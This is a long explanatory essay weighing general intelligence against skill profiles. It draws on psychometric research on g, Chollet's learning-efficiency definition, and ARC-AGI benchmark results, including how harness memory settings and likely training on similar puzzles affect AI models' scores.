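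If the model is right, the difference between the two products must be zero, because both contain the same four loadings. Real data rarely give exactly zero. For Spearman's four branches of study, 0.83 × 0.64 − 0.78 × 0.67 is about 0.01, while pairing them differently gives 0.83 × 0.64 − 0.70 × 0.67, or about 0.06. Both differences are small enough to be chance in a group of that size. A difference of zero would show that one factor is enough to describe the correlations, but a single mental ability is only one of several possible causes.

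The square of a test's loading on g is the share of the test's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that g accounts for. For the four tests, the shares are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. On average, then, g accounts for less than half (43.5%) of the variance in people's scores.

This leaves a lot of room for uneven profiles. Suppose Ben is one standard deviation above average on g, which puts him ahead of about 84% of people. His expected score on the word list is only half a standard deviation above average. If scores follow a bell curve, he has about a 28% chance of scoring below average on the word list and about a 9% chance on vocabulary.

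### How strong the correlations are

The figures in this invented example are fairly realistic. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of test scores from the twentieth century and found positive correlations in all of them. A general factor usually accounted for about 40% of the differences in performance. Some of the data came from researchers who had said there was no such factor.

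In UK Biobank, a very large health study of British adults, a general factor again accounted for 40% of the variance, this time across four short tests. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports this figure, along with correlations among the tests of 0.30 to about 0.41. School tests can correlate much more strongly. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, Kyllonen gives correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 among the OECD's international tests of mathematics, reading, science and problem-solving.

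The percentage of variance attributed to g depends on the method. The UK Biobank researchers also calculated a principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible. It accounted for 55% of the variance in the same four tests. A principal component includes some of the variance specific to each test as well as the variance the tests share, so it usually accounts for a larger percentage than a factor does. In the invented example, it would account for about 57%, compared with 43.5% for g.

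The percentage also depends on the tests. *Multifactorial structure of cognitive assessment tests in the UK Biobank* used nine variables from the same study and found only 24% for the first factor and 32% for the first component. Two of the tests, reaction time and remembering matching pairs, were only very weakly related to the others. Kyllonen's range for the general factor is 30–70%, which is wide but well above zero.

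A pattern limited to rich Western countries, where nearly everyone has spent years taking similar tests, would be a problem for the theory. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) covers 97 samples with 52,340 people in all. In 71 samples, the analysis produced a single factor straight away. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several factors that were correlated enough to yield one general factor. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average, about as much as in the West. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that finding one factor in every dataset doesn't prove that it is the same factor each time, though that is the obvious explanation.

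There is good evidence that g is not just a product of the tests a psychologist happens to choose. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) report that when the same people took three widely used batteries of tests, the general factors from the three were completely correlated, so a person who ranked high on one battery's general factor would rank just as high on the others'. However, all three batteries were made up of the kinds of tasks psychologists put in intelligence tests, so the result provides little evidence about cookery or football.

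Stephen Jay Gould made the more basic objection that factor analysis was bound to produce a general factor, whatever the data. Deary and colleagues say that this is incorrect. Factor analysis summarises correlations that are already in the data. If the correlations in the table above were all zero, no set of sizeable loadings in the factor model could reproduce them.

### Narrow skills, broad abilities and g

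Spearman's simple model fails when some tests resemble one another. Suppose we replace number series with a reading test that has the same loading of 0.7. Vocabulary and reading both depend on knowing words, so they might correlate at 0.66 instead of 0.56. The tetrad difference is then 0.66 × 0.30 − 0.48 × 0.35, or 0.03 instead of zero, and one factor no longer accounts for all the correlations.

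Spearman had already found that, at the preparatory school, two kinds of Latin work had something in common, as did two kinds of French work, but the two common elements correlated at only 0.86 even after his corrections. He treated such cases as minor exceptions. Thurstone's primary abilities showed that they were too large and too regular to be treated that way.

Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) combined the two positions in a hierarchy with three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow skills, such as inductive reasoning, which psychologists test by asking for the next number in a series. The middle level contains eight broad abilities, including memory, visual perception and retrieving ideas quickly. The top level is g. All three affect a person's performance at the same time. Ana might score low on a number series because her general ability is low, she is bad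 at reasoning problems, she is bad at number series in particular, or she slept badly.

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model of 2001 merged Carroll's hierarchy with an earlier one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. Its versions generally have eight to ten broad abilities and around 80 narrow ones. School psychologists use the model widely to describe pupils' strengths and weaknesses. In work for the OECD, Kyllonen considered it as a basis for choosing tests for AI systems.

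The broad abilities are substantially correlated. Bryan and Mayer (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences*, combined the results of 60 articles and found an average correlation between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the method. This is higher than most correlations between single tests, as we would expect from the theory, because a broad ability combines several tests and their peculiarities partly cancel out.

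Kyllonen reports criticisms that CHC contains more abilities than the evidence justifies and that its users tend to play down the general factor, even though it often matters more than the broad abilities. A rival hierarchy, which places verbal ability, perception and mental image rotation directly below g, fits some data slightly better. Wendy Johnson, who helped develop it, doesn't claim that it shows the true divisions of the mind. Factor analysis, she says, "spits back at us only what we put into it". So the evidence for a general factor is much stronger than the evidence for any particular list of abilities below it.

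### Fluid and crystallised ability

Cattell and Horn's most influential distinction was between fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability, also called fluid reasoning, is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A typical test shows a grid of abstract patterns with one missing, and the person has to work out the rule and choose the missing one. Crystallised ability is the ability to use what one has already learned, as in tests of vocabulary and general knowledge.

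Fluid and crystallised ability are strongly correlated but change differently with age. Deary and colleagues describe average crystallised scores as fairly stable from young adulthood to old age, while average fluid scores fall from young or middle adulthood onwards. At 70, Ana may know as many words as she did at 30 but be noticeably slower at an unfamiliar puzzle. This difference would be very hard to explain if there were only one ability.

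It is much easier to reconcile with the hierarchy. Cattell thought that people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge, so people with more of this ability learn more, and they can keep what they learned after the ability declines. Fluid skills also tend to decline together. General fluid ability accounts for at least half of the differences between people in how fast skills such as memory, speed and reasoning decline with age. People also largely keep their rank, since scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80.

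Horn used the distinction to argue against general intelligence. He and Cattell expected different batteries of tests to produce different general factors, but Johnson and Bouchard found that the factors were the same. They conclude that g and fluid ability are largely the same thing. If so, the general factor mostly reflects the ability to reason through new problems, and a vocabulary test measures it only indirectly, through what people learned earlier.

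### School and work

Intelligence tests predict success at school very well. Deary and colleagues cite correlations of up to 0.8 between test scores at about age 11 and results in national examinations at 16. A positive correlation is to be expected from the positive manifold, because school examinations are themselves mental tests. Education in turn seems to raise intelligence a little.

Work is a better test, because most jobs are very different from exams. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51, a figure psychologists repeated for decades. They reached it by correcting the observed correlations upwards, partly because supervisors' ratings are unreliable and partly because researchers can usually study only the applicants a firm has hired.

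The second correction is for range restriction. If a firm hires the half of its applicants with the best test scores, the scores of those hired will vary much less than those of all the applicants, which lowers any correlation between scores and performance. The spread falls to 0.60 of its original value, so an analyst would multiply the observed correlation by about 1.67.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that analysts had applied such corrections to the wrong studies. In many studies, the firm tested existing employees, whom it had chosen some other way, such as by interview. Interviews and ability tests correlate only modestly, so choosing people by interview hardly narrows the range of their test scores, and the right correction is then usually less than 10%. But analysts calculated the correction using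 data from studies of applicants, where the narrowing can be severe, and applied it to all the studies.

Sackett and colleagues admit they had made the mistake themselves. With better corrections, the estimates for most ways of choosing staff fell by 0.10 to 0.20, and structured interviews, in which every candidate is asked the same planned questions, had the highest estimate. The estimate for cognitive ability was 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covers only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people, and reports an estimate of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

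These revisions cut the share of the variance in job performance that ability accounts for from about 26% (a correlation of 0.51) to about 10% (0.31) or 5% (0.22). Some psychologists think the new figures are too low, because they don't allow for how complex the job is and because a supervisor's rating may not reflect how much an employee knows. Ability does seem to matter somewhat more in complex jobs.

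A small correlation can still matter. Childhood test scores correlate with later mortality at only 0.15 to 0.20, yet Deary and colleagues report that people who were one standard deviation more intelligent in youth had a 20–25% lower risk of death and various illnesses over the following decades.

*Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes Arthur Jensen's finding that the parts of an intelligence test with the highest loadings on g were generally the best at predicting school grades. This is evidence against the idea that the tests' predictive power comes from particular skills instead of g. But what remains of a test after removing g can also predict grades and job performance. In *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Nye, Ma and Wee (2022) likewise question the old consensus that narrow abilities add nothing to general ability for predicting job performance.

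### Intelligence and strength

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that the word "intelligence" could be useful even if g is not a single thing in the head. He compares intelligence to strength. When people say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, they mean that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and many other things. People don't list all of these because they are so closely correlated that someone who is better at one is probably better at the others.

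Alexander grants that the word has limits. There may be no answer to whether Tyson or the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger is stronger, or whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven, but Einstein was clearly more intelligent than a toddler. Alexander also says the word "strength" would be worthless if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win a fight. So his defence depends on the correlations being reasonably high.

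Alexander illustrates this with the SAT, an American college entrance test. Its verbal and mathematical scores correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. The comparison probably makes intelligence look more unified than it is, although mental abilities do correlate. Gripping with each hand is nearly the same task, whereas verbal and mathematical questions are supposed to be different. The SAT correlation is also high for two mental tests. Correlations in UK Biobank were only 0.30 to 0.41, although the tests there were short and some were not very reliable.

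One critic replied by imagining a "football quotient" that adds up a player's scores for dribbling, shooting and so on. It would be a decent guide to who is good at football, and perhaps even at basketball. But it would miss a lot about goalkeepers, and two players with the same quotient could have quite different skills. The critic thinks IQ is like this, and so barely disagrees with Alexander.

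The main disagreement is about how far abilities that go together in humans also go together in animals and machines. Both halves of the SAT consist of written questions, so the critic proposes a football test with a written half and a physical half. Among American adults, scores on the two halves would probably correlate moderately, since people who play the game tend to learn its rules. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, might have come near the top on the written half and would have scored nothing on the physical one. A trained monkey would do the reverse. In the critic's view, human abilities go together largely because nearly all humans have the same basic capacities, including sight, long-term memory and language, whereas a machine can have one of these without the others.

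The argument is less damaging to Alexander's claim about people, and he has other evidence for it. Humans are better than chimpanzees at verbal and mathematical problems, and at almost everything else that takes thought. This comparison between species may be a stronger argument for general ability than Spearman's correlations, because the general factor, g, measures only differences between people. If everyone had the same general ability, g would vanish from the test scores, but humans would still be able to learn geometry, navigation and law while chimpanzees could not.

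### What this leaves of the skill matrix

Someone who believes in general ability can accept the reporting claim. Spearman needed a table of test scores to calculate g, and his theory implies that a profile contains much that g leaves out. The same is true of genetic influences on test scores. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* found that a general factor accounted for an average of 46.8% of the genetic variance in twelve tests, while the other 53.2% was specific to particular tests.

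It is less clear how useful a profile is in practice. Zaboski, Kranzler and Gage (2018) describe how psychologists have moved over the past century from overall scores to patterns of strengths and weaknesses and back again. Kyllonen notes that teachers like detailed profiles, but that the differences within them are often too unreliable to mean much. If Ana scores 50 for arithmetic and 53 for spatial reasoning, the three-point difference may well be noise, and it would be safer to report her overall level.

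The evidence firmly supports Spearman against the claim that mental skills are separate. People's skills at different mental tests are partly distinct, but they are not independent. Anyone defending independence has to look beyond ordinary tests, perhaps to bodily skills or to machines.

Believers in general ability are divided over the identity claim. Alexander treats "intelligence" as shorthand for a bundle of correlated skills, which is compatible with intelligence being nothing more than those skills. Many psychologists mean something stronger. Deary and colleagues quote a well-known definition of intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly, though they add that nobody knows what causes the correlations. By that definition, the player who learned her chess in a month may well be more intelligent than the one who took twenty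 years.

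## The case for learning efficiency over skill

A skill matrix gives two equally skilled chess players the same score, even if one learned much faster than the other. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence should record the difference. He defines intelligence as learning efficiency, which is how much skill an agent gains on new tasks for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience.

### Buying skill

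Chollet's main argument is that developers can make a machine as skilled as they like without making it any better at handling new problems. They can write the solution into the program or give it so much practice that hardly anything in the test is new to it.

OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first attempt.

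An extreme case is a program that stores a good response to every situation it has encountered. In a new situation, it copies the response stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game superbly, but it would still fail in a situation unlike all of them. More data would raise its score without changing how it handles unfamiliar situations.

Skill at chess is a better sign of intelligence in people than in programs, because nobody is born knowing chess or has 45,000 years to practise it. A strong human player must be a fairly good learner. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its engineers may have done most of the thinking. People can also gain skill through extensive experience, though on a smaller scale, as Ana did by living in her house for years.

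Skill can be bought with money and data, which is a strong argument against judging intelligence by one score. It is a weaker argument against judging it by a whole profile of scores, because buying skill at thousands of unrelated tasks would be very expensive, and an agent that does well at all of them may simply be good at learning. But a company with enough money and data could still buy skill at a great many tasks.

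### The measure, term by term

Chollet's formula, with the notation slightly simplified, is:

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The scope, T, is the set of tasks over which we want to measure intelligence. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is how much we value reaching that level. C is a course of practice that gets the agent to that level, and p is the probability of that course, so an agent that succeeds only sometimes gets less credit.

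GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far the final test goes beyond the practice. Chollet defines it using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. GD depends on how much we would have to add to the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice to make it pass the test. It is 0 if we need to add nothing, and 1 if neither the practice nor the agent's starting knowledge helps at all. In Thorndike and Woodworth's experiment, a test on more rectangles would have had a low GD, and a test on circles a higher one.

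P stands for priors, the share of the solution the agent has at the start. E stands for experience, the relevant new information the agent receives during practice, measured on the same scale. Repeated information counts toward E again only if the agent has not yet learned it.

Suppose Ana and Ben play 100 rounds of an unfamiliar card game and end up equally good. Ana learned everything she needed in the first 10 rounds, while Ben needed all 100. Both started with 20% of the solution, so P is 0.2, and GD is 0.5. Let E be 0.8 for Ana and 3.8 for Ben, who had to see the same things many times. If ω and θ are both 1 and each of them was certain to succeed, their scores are:

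$$\text{Ana: } \frac{0.5}{0.2+0.8} = 0.5 \qquad \text{Ben: } \frac{0.5}{0.2+3.8} = 0.125$$

A skill matrix would show a tie, but by Chollet's measure Ana is four times as intelligent as Ben on this task.

Suppose a programmer writes 90% of the solution into a machine, and the machine learns the other 10% by playing. P + E is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, the same as Ana's. But GD can't exceed the share of the solution that the machine lacked at the start, so the machine scores at most 0.1.

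By the same reasoning, a being born with a perfect understanding of mathematics would score zero for mathematics, since it would have nothing left to learn. Chollet would say that it has knowledge rather than intelligence, but many people would find this as hard to accept as the claim that the two chess players are equally intelligent.

The measure also ignores how much time, energy and computation the agent uses, although Chollet says these could be added. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers the measure as a guide to designing tests and does not claim it is the one true definition of intelligence.

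### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose collection of definitions came up earlier, proposed a rival measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They summarise intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it like this:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in \mathcal{E}} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward has a fixed limit. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's algorithmic complexity in bits. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

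Legg and Hutter's formula is a composite score for a skill matrix with infinitely many columns, one for each environment. It doesn't depend on how the agent acquired its skill. Suppose two agents earn the same rewards in every environment, but one works out each environment as it goes, while the other starts with a huge library of ready-made strategies. The formula gives them the same score, whereas Chollet's gives the second agent a much lower one because its library counts as priors.

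Learning helps an agent score well on Legg and Hutter's measure. The agent isn't told which environment it is in, and rewards count from the first move, so an agent that learns quickly will collect more. But learning speed raises the score only through this extra reward, and the measure makes no deduction for what the agent already knows.

Chollet also rejects measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. He thinks a measure needs a limited scope, and that human tasks are the only scope we can assess meaningfully at present.

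*Defining Intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) distinguishes skill from intelligence much as Chollet does. It defines intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals, using perception and thought in a human or computation in a machine. It argues that if developers have trained a system on the kind of problem in the test, a high score shows artificial achievement or expertise instead. For example, a program might pass a law exam after training on thousands of old exam papers. Unlike Chollet's definition, this one doesn't include efficiency, so an agent that solves a new problem after a great deal of trial and error can still get full credit.

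In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai concluded that there was more evidence of artificial expertise than of artificial intelligence. AI systems have since improved a great deal at unfamiliar problems, and much of the evidence for this comes from a series of tests that Chollet started.

### The first two ARC tests

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with his theory. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. In one task, the transformation completes a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

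Chollet tried to hold priors and experience constant in his tasks. They require only what some psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that humans seem to be born with. They involve no words or cultural symbols, and every task is different, so practice should help little.

ARC-AGI-1 was still a rough test of learning efficiency. It recorded only whether an answer was right, not how much experience the test-taker had needed. The human baseline was also weak, since it came from only three people, all with high IQs. Each task had been solved by at least one of them. Chollet had no evidence yet that a high score predicted success at anything else, and he warned that the test might be solvable by unintelligent shortcuts, as chess was.

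The winners of a 2020 competition scored about 20%, largely by searching huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% in July 2026, matching the previous best.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules take more steps to work out. People take about five minutes per task on average, instead of 30 seconds. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, and Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026.

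Some of this improvement may have come from practice on similar puzzles rather than from more efficient learning. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that developers had trained their models on many such puzzles, deliberately or not. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check its answers and train on the correct ones, millions of times over. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta while working. ARC uses this colour code, but the foundation had given Gemini only the numbers and had not mentioned ARC. So Gemini had almost certainly seen ARC material, although this doesn't show how much that material helped.

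### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the aim. The designers tried to make every game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

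A player's score on each level depends on how many actions the player took (a), compared with a human baseline (h):

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, an unfinished level scores zero, and credit for beating the baseline is capped. The foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with learning efficiency. This is reasonable for E in Chollet's formula, because each action gives the player some experience of the game. But the score doesn't measure P, because the designers assume that nobody needs more than Core Knowledge.

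Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what the foundation means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions, counting only the people who completed it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

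These are the record scores on the set of games that the foundation uses to test leading models:

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

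### Astra's two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. It also determines how much the model can remember from one move to the next.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long. These are general features that OpenAI offers its customers, not ones designed for solving the games.

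Memory makes a very large difference to scores. OpenAI had already found that similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the models used different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

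Chollet accepts general settings of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects only to harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. One such harness, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence there probably came from the harness's designers.

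The Provider Adapter seems fairer than the Standard harness for judging how efficiently Astra learns, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a person who lost her train of thought after every move would look like a slow learner. ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage with notes alone. The gap between the scores also means that learning efficiency depends on the harness as well as the model, much as the man in Manhattan owed part of his skill to his notebook.

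With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. So it learned these games from less experience than most of the people who completed them. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than humans even after it could finish the games. It now says that once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

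However, the score covers only what Astra learned from the games themselves. The foundation keeps the test games secret and makes them different from the public ones, but it can't control what else a model has practised on, and OpenAI released Astra about six months after the full format became public. There was a similar worry about Opus 5. The Decoder reports that on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on the earlier Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same kind, which would mean the skill came from practice. But this is weak evidence from one private test, and it doesn't bear directly on Astra. How to account for the prior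 experience of a model, or a species, is a large question in its own right.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score counts only actions in the game, not the computation used to choose them. Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game before bonuses. Someone who considers efficient thinking part of intelligence would give Astra a lower mark.

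ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. A high score is good evidence that a system learns efficiently in that kind of setting, but much weaker evidence that it could learn to run a business or comfort a child.

### A matrix of learning rates

The last point leads to the most serious problem for Chollet's view. If agents learn quickly in some areas and slowly in others, learning efficiency may be just as divided as skill. Suppose these are the hours of practice that Ana and Ben need to reach a set standard:

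| | A new language | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 80 |
| Ben | 80 | 20 |

Asking which of two learners is more efficient raises the same problem as asking which has more skill. We can average their results across tasks, but the answer depends on how much each task counts. Chollet's formula takes such an average, with ω as the weight, so it turns a matrix of learning rates into a composite score. A defender of the identity claim could add "learning a language in 20 hours" to the list of tasks and keep the claim unchanged.

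Chollet himself gives evidence that human learning is uneven. People are extremely good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. They cope well with puzzles in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Chollet argues that this is because evolution equipped us to find our way around a landscape.

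AI models seem uneven too. *ARC-AGI-3* says that current models can automate work in areas where they have enough knowledge and can check their answers exactly. It claims that people's reasoning, by contrast, is not tied to what they know about a subject. That is probably too generous to people, given Ceci's later finding that everyday expertise often fails to carry over to unfamiliar problems.

One answer is that learning rates are more basic than skills. If we know how fast Ana learns languages and how much she has practised, we can estimate how good she will be at Spanish. We can't work out how fast she learns from her Spanish score alone, because she might have learned quickly or practised for years. So a matrix of learning rates would improve on a matrix of skills, even if no general ability explained those rates.

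A better answer explains how learning could be both general and uneven. In a comment on the forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, the writer Kaj Sotala suggests that the closest thing to a general intelligence module may be a "skill acquisition module". It would produce specialised modules for particular subjects, but would not be generally intelligent by itself. Similarly, in Chollet's theory an intelligent system produces "skill programs", and the intelligence belongs to that system.

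Sotala adds that people are probably limited by how easily they can translate a subject into one of the forms the brain naturally works in. On this account, Ana and Ben could have equally good general modules, which would affect how fast they learn everything, and still differ on particular tasks. Ana might be slow with mazes because she has trouble picturing space, and Ben slow with languages because he has trouble telling unfamiliar sounds apart.

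Another commenter on the post points out that people can become chemical engineers or programmers, although evolution never had the chance to produce a special module for either. Some fairly general ability must make this possible, even if it depends on older abilities such as language and vision.

But if the module is general and people differ in how good theirs is, people who learn one thing quickly should tend to learn other things quickly. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow argued against this in *The Ability to Learn* (1946), because he found that how much people improved on one task barely predicted how much they would improve on another. His evidence is weaker than it sounds, because improvement is the difference between two scores that both contain errors, and people who start out well have less room to improve. Tests of fluid ability require people to work out new rules on the spot,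 and fluid ability is closely connected to the general factor, which suggests that learning is more unified than Woodrow thought.

Sotala's suggestion is also hard to test. If Ana learns slowly, we can always say that the subject was a poor fit for her brain, just as Thorndike and Woodworth could always find a shared element when practice carried over. To test it, researchers would have to predict which subjects suit which learners, then check whether a general difference in learning speed remained. Until then, the most plausible view is that learning efficiency is structured much like Carroll's hierarchy of abilities, with a general part and many narrower ones.

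## Whether knowing a familiar house counts as intelligence

Ana finds things in her own house much faster than Ben does, because she has lived there for years. If intelligence is only a collection of skills, this seems to make her a little more intelligent than him. A simple thought experiment turns this into an argument against the identity claim:

1. Being intelligent is nothing more than having the skills in the matrix.
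2. Finding things in Ana's house is one of those skills, and Ana is much better at it than Ben.
3. So, to that extent, Ana is more intelligent than Ben.
4. But Ana is better at it only because she has lived there, and living in a house doesn't make anyone more intelligent.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 and conflicts with line 4. A defender of the identity claim has to show that something is wrong with line 2 or line 4.

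In the small table of fictional scores, whether Ben is clearly more able than Ana depends on whether we include the column for Ana's house, which covers the contents of her cupboards. With that column, Ana and Ben both average 63 across the five tests. Without it, Ana averages 55 and Ben averages 68.75. Ben is then ahead on all four remaining tests, so no way of weighting them could put Ana in front.

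Probably nobody would put Ana's house in a serious matrix, as a defender might point out, but the identity claim gives no reason to leave it out. The task has clear conditions and a clear score, and finding the scissors is useful. People would leave it out because it mostly measures familiarity, but that is a good reason only if intelligence is something other than the scores.

### Three houses

A second invented example separates ability from exposure, which is the practice or information a person already has. The figures are the average number of seconds Ana and Ben take to find an item, so lower is better.

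| | Ana's house | Ben's house | Third house, new to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Ben | 60 | 10 | 50 |

The third house gives the fairest comparison of ability, because neither of them has been there before. Ben is 20 seconds faster.

Ana takes 10 seconds at home and 70 in the third house, but the difference may not be due to familiarity alone, because the houses may not be equally difficult. Ben, a stranger in both, takes 60 seconds in Ana's house and 50 in the third, so hers seems to be about 10 seconds harder. Ana would therefore take about 80 seconds in her own house if she were a stranger there, and familiarity saves her about 70. She takes 70 seconds in both Ben's house and the third, so his seems to be no harder, and familiarity saves him about 40.

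Comparing Ana with Ben in her house mixes the effects of familiarity and searching skill. She beats him by 50 seconds, which is the 70 she gains from familiarity minus the 20 she loses because he is better at searching. This assumes that the two effects add. If every stranger instead takes a fifth longer in Ana's house than in the third house, she would take 84 seconds there as a stranger, and familiarity would save her 74.

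Familiarity can also hide a difference in ability. Ana and Ben each take 10 seconds to find the scissors at home, because they already know which drawer to walk to. If we tested them only at home, we would wrongly conclude that they were equally good at searching.

So a matrix can separate familiarity from ability if it has enough columns and someone records which houses each person has been in. But that record isn't one of the matrix's scores. Without it, Ana's 10 seconds could equally well mean that she has a remarkable talent for searching houses of that type.

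### Accepting the result

A defender can reject line 4 and say that Ana is more intelligent in her own house. This view has some support in psychology. Sternberg (1984) defines intelligent behaviour partly as adapting to, shaping and choosing the environments that matter in one's life. Ana has adapted to her house and shaped it by deciding where everything goes. Another part of Sternberg's theory emphasises coping with novelty and making skills automatic, and Ana can fetch the scissors without thinking.

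Intelligence tests also reward some kinds of familiarity, such as knowing what words mean. But most adults in a country have had many chances to learn the words in a vocabulary test, so how many they know depends partly on how well they learn. Ben has had no chance to learn his way around Ana's kitchen, so his unfamiliarity with it doesn't show how well he learns.

Accepting the result has strange consequences. Suppose Ben rearranges Ana's cupboards while she is at work. She can no longer find things quickly at home, so she has become less intelligent, although nothing about her has changed. If Ben then sends her a list of where he put everything, she becomes more intelligent again. Someone who thinks intelligence belongs to an agent in its context might accept this, but most people would say that Ana lost some useful information and got it back.

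All three claims can still hold under this reply, but the identity claim becomes much less interesting. The dispute was about whether intelligence is a collection of skills. The claim is now about competence, which hardly anyone doubts is a collection of skills.

### Houses in general

A defender could instead reject line 2 and replace the column for Ana's house with one for houses in general. Suppose the new column averages the times for 100 houses, made up of Ana's, Ben's and 98 others in which they perform as they did in the third house. Ana averages 69.4 seconds and Ben 49.7. Ana's knowledge of her own house now makes almost no difference to her average, and Ben correctly ranks higher.

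The new column is less useful for some purposes, such as choosing who should fetch the scissors from Ana's kitchen. Ana is the better choice, but Ben has the higher average. It is also unclear why we should average over houses rather than over all buildings or all kinds of searching. This is part of a general problem about how to split and merge tasks.

The reply also assumes that people who are good at finding things in one house tend to be good at it in others. If every house required a completely separate skill, the average would be a poor guide to how anyone would do in the next one. This assumption is in tension with the claim that the skills are separate, and whether it is right depends on how well knowledge of one place transfers to another.

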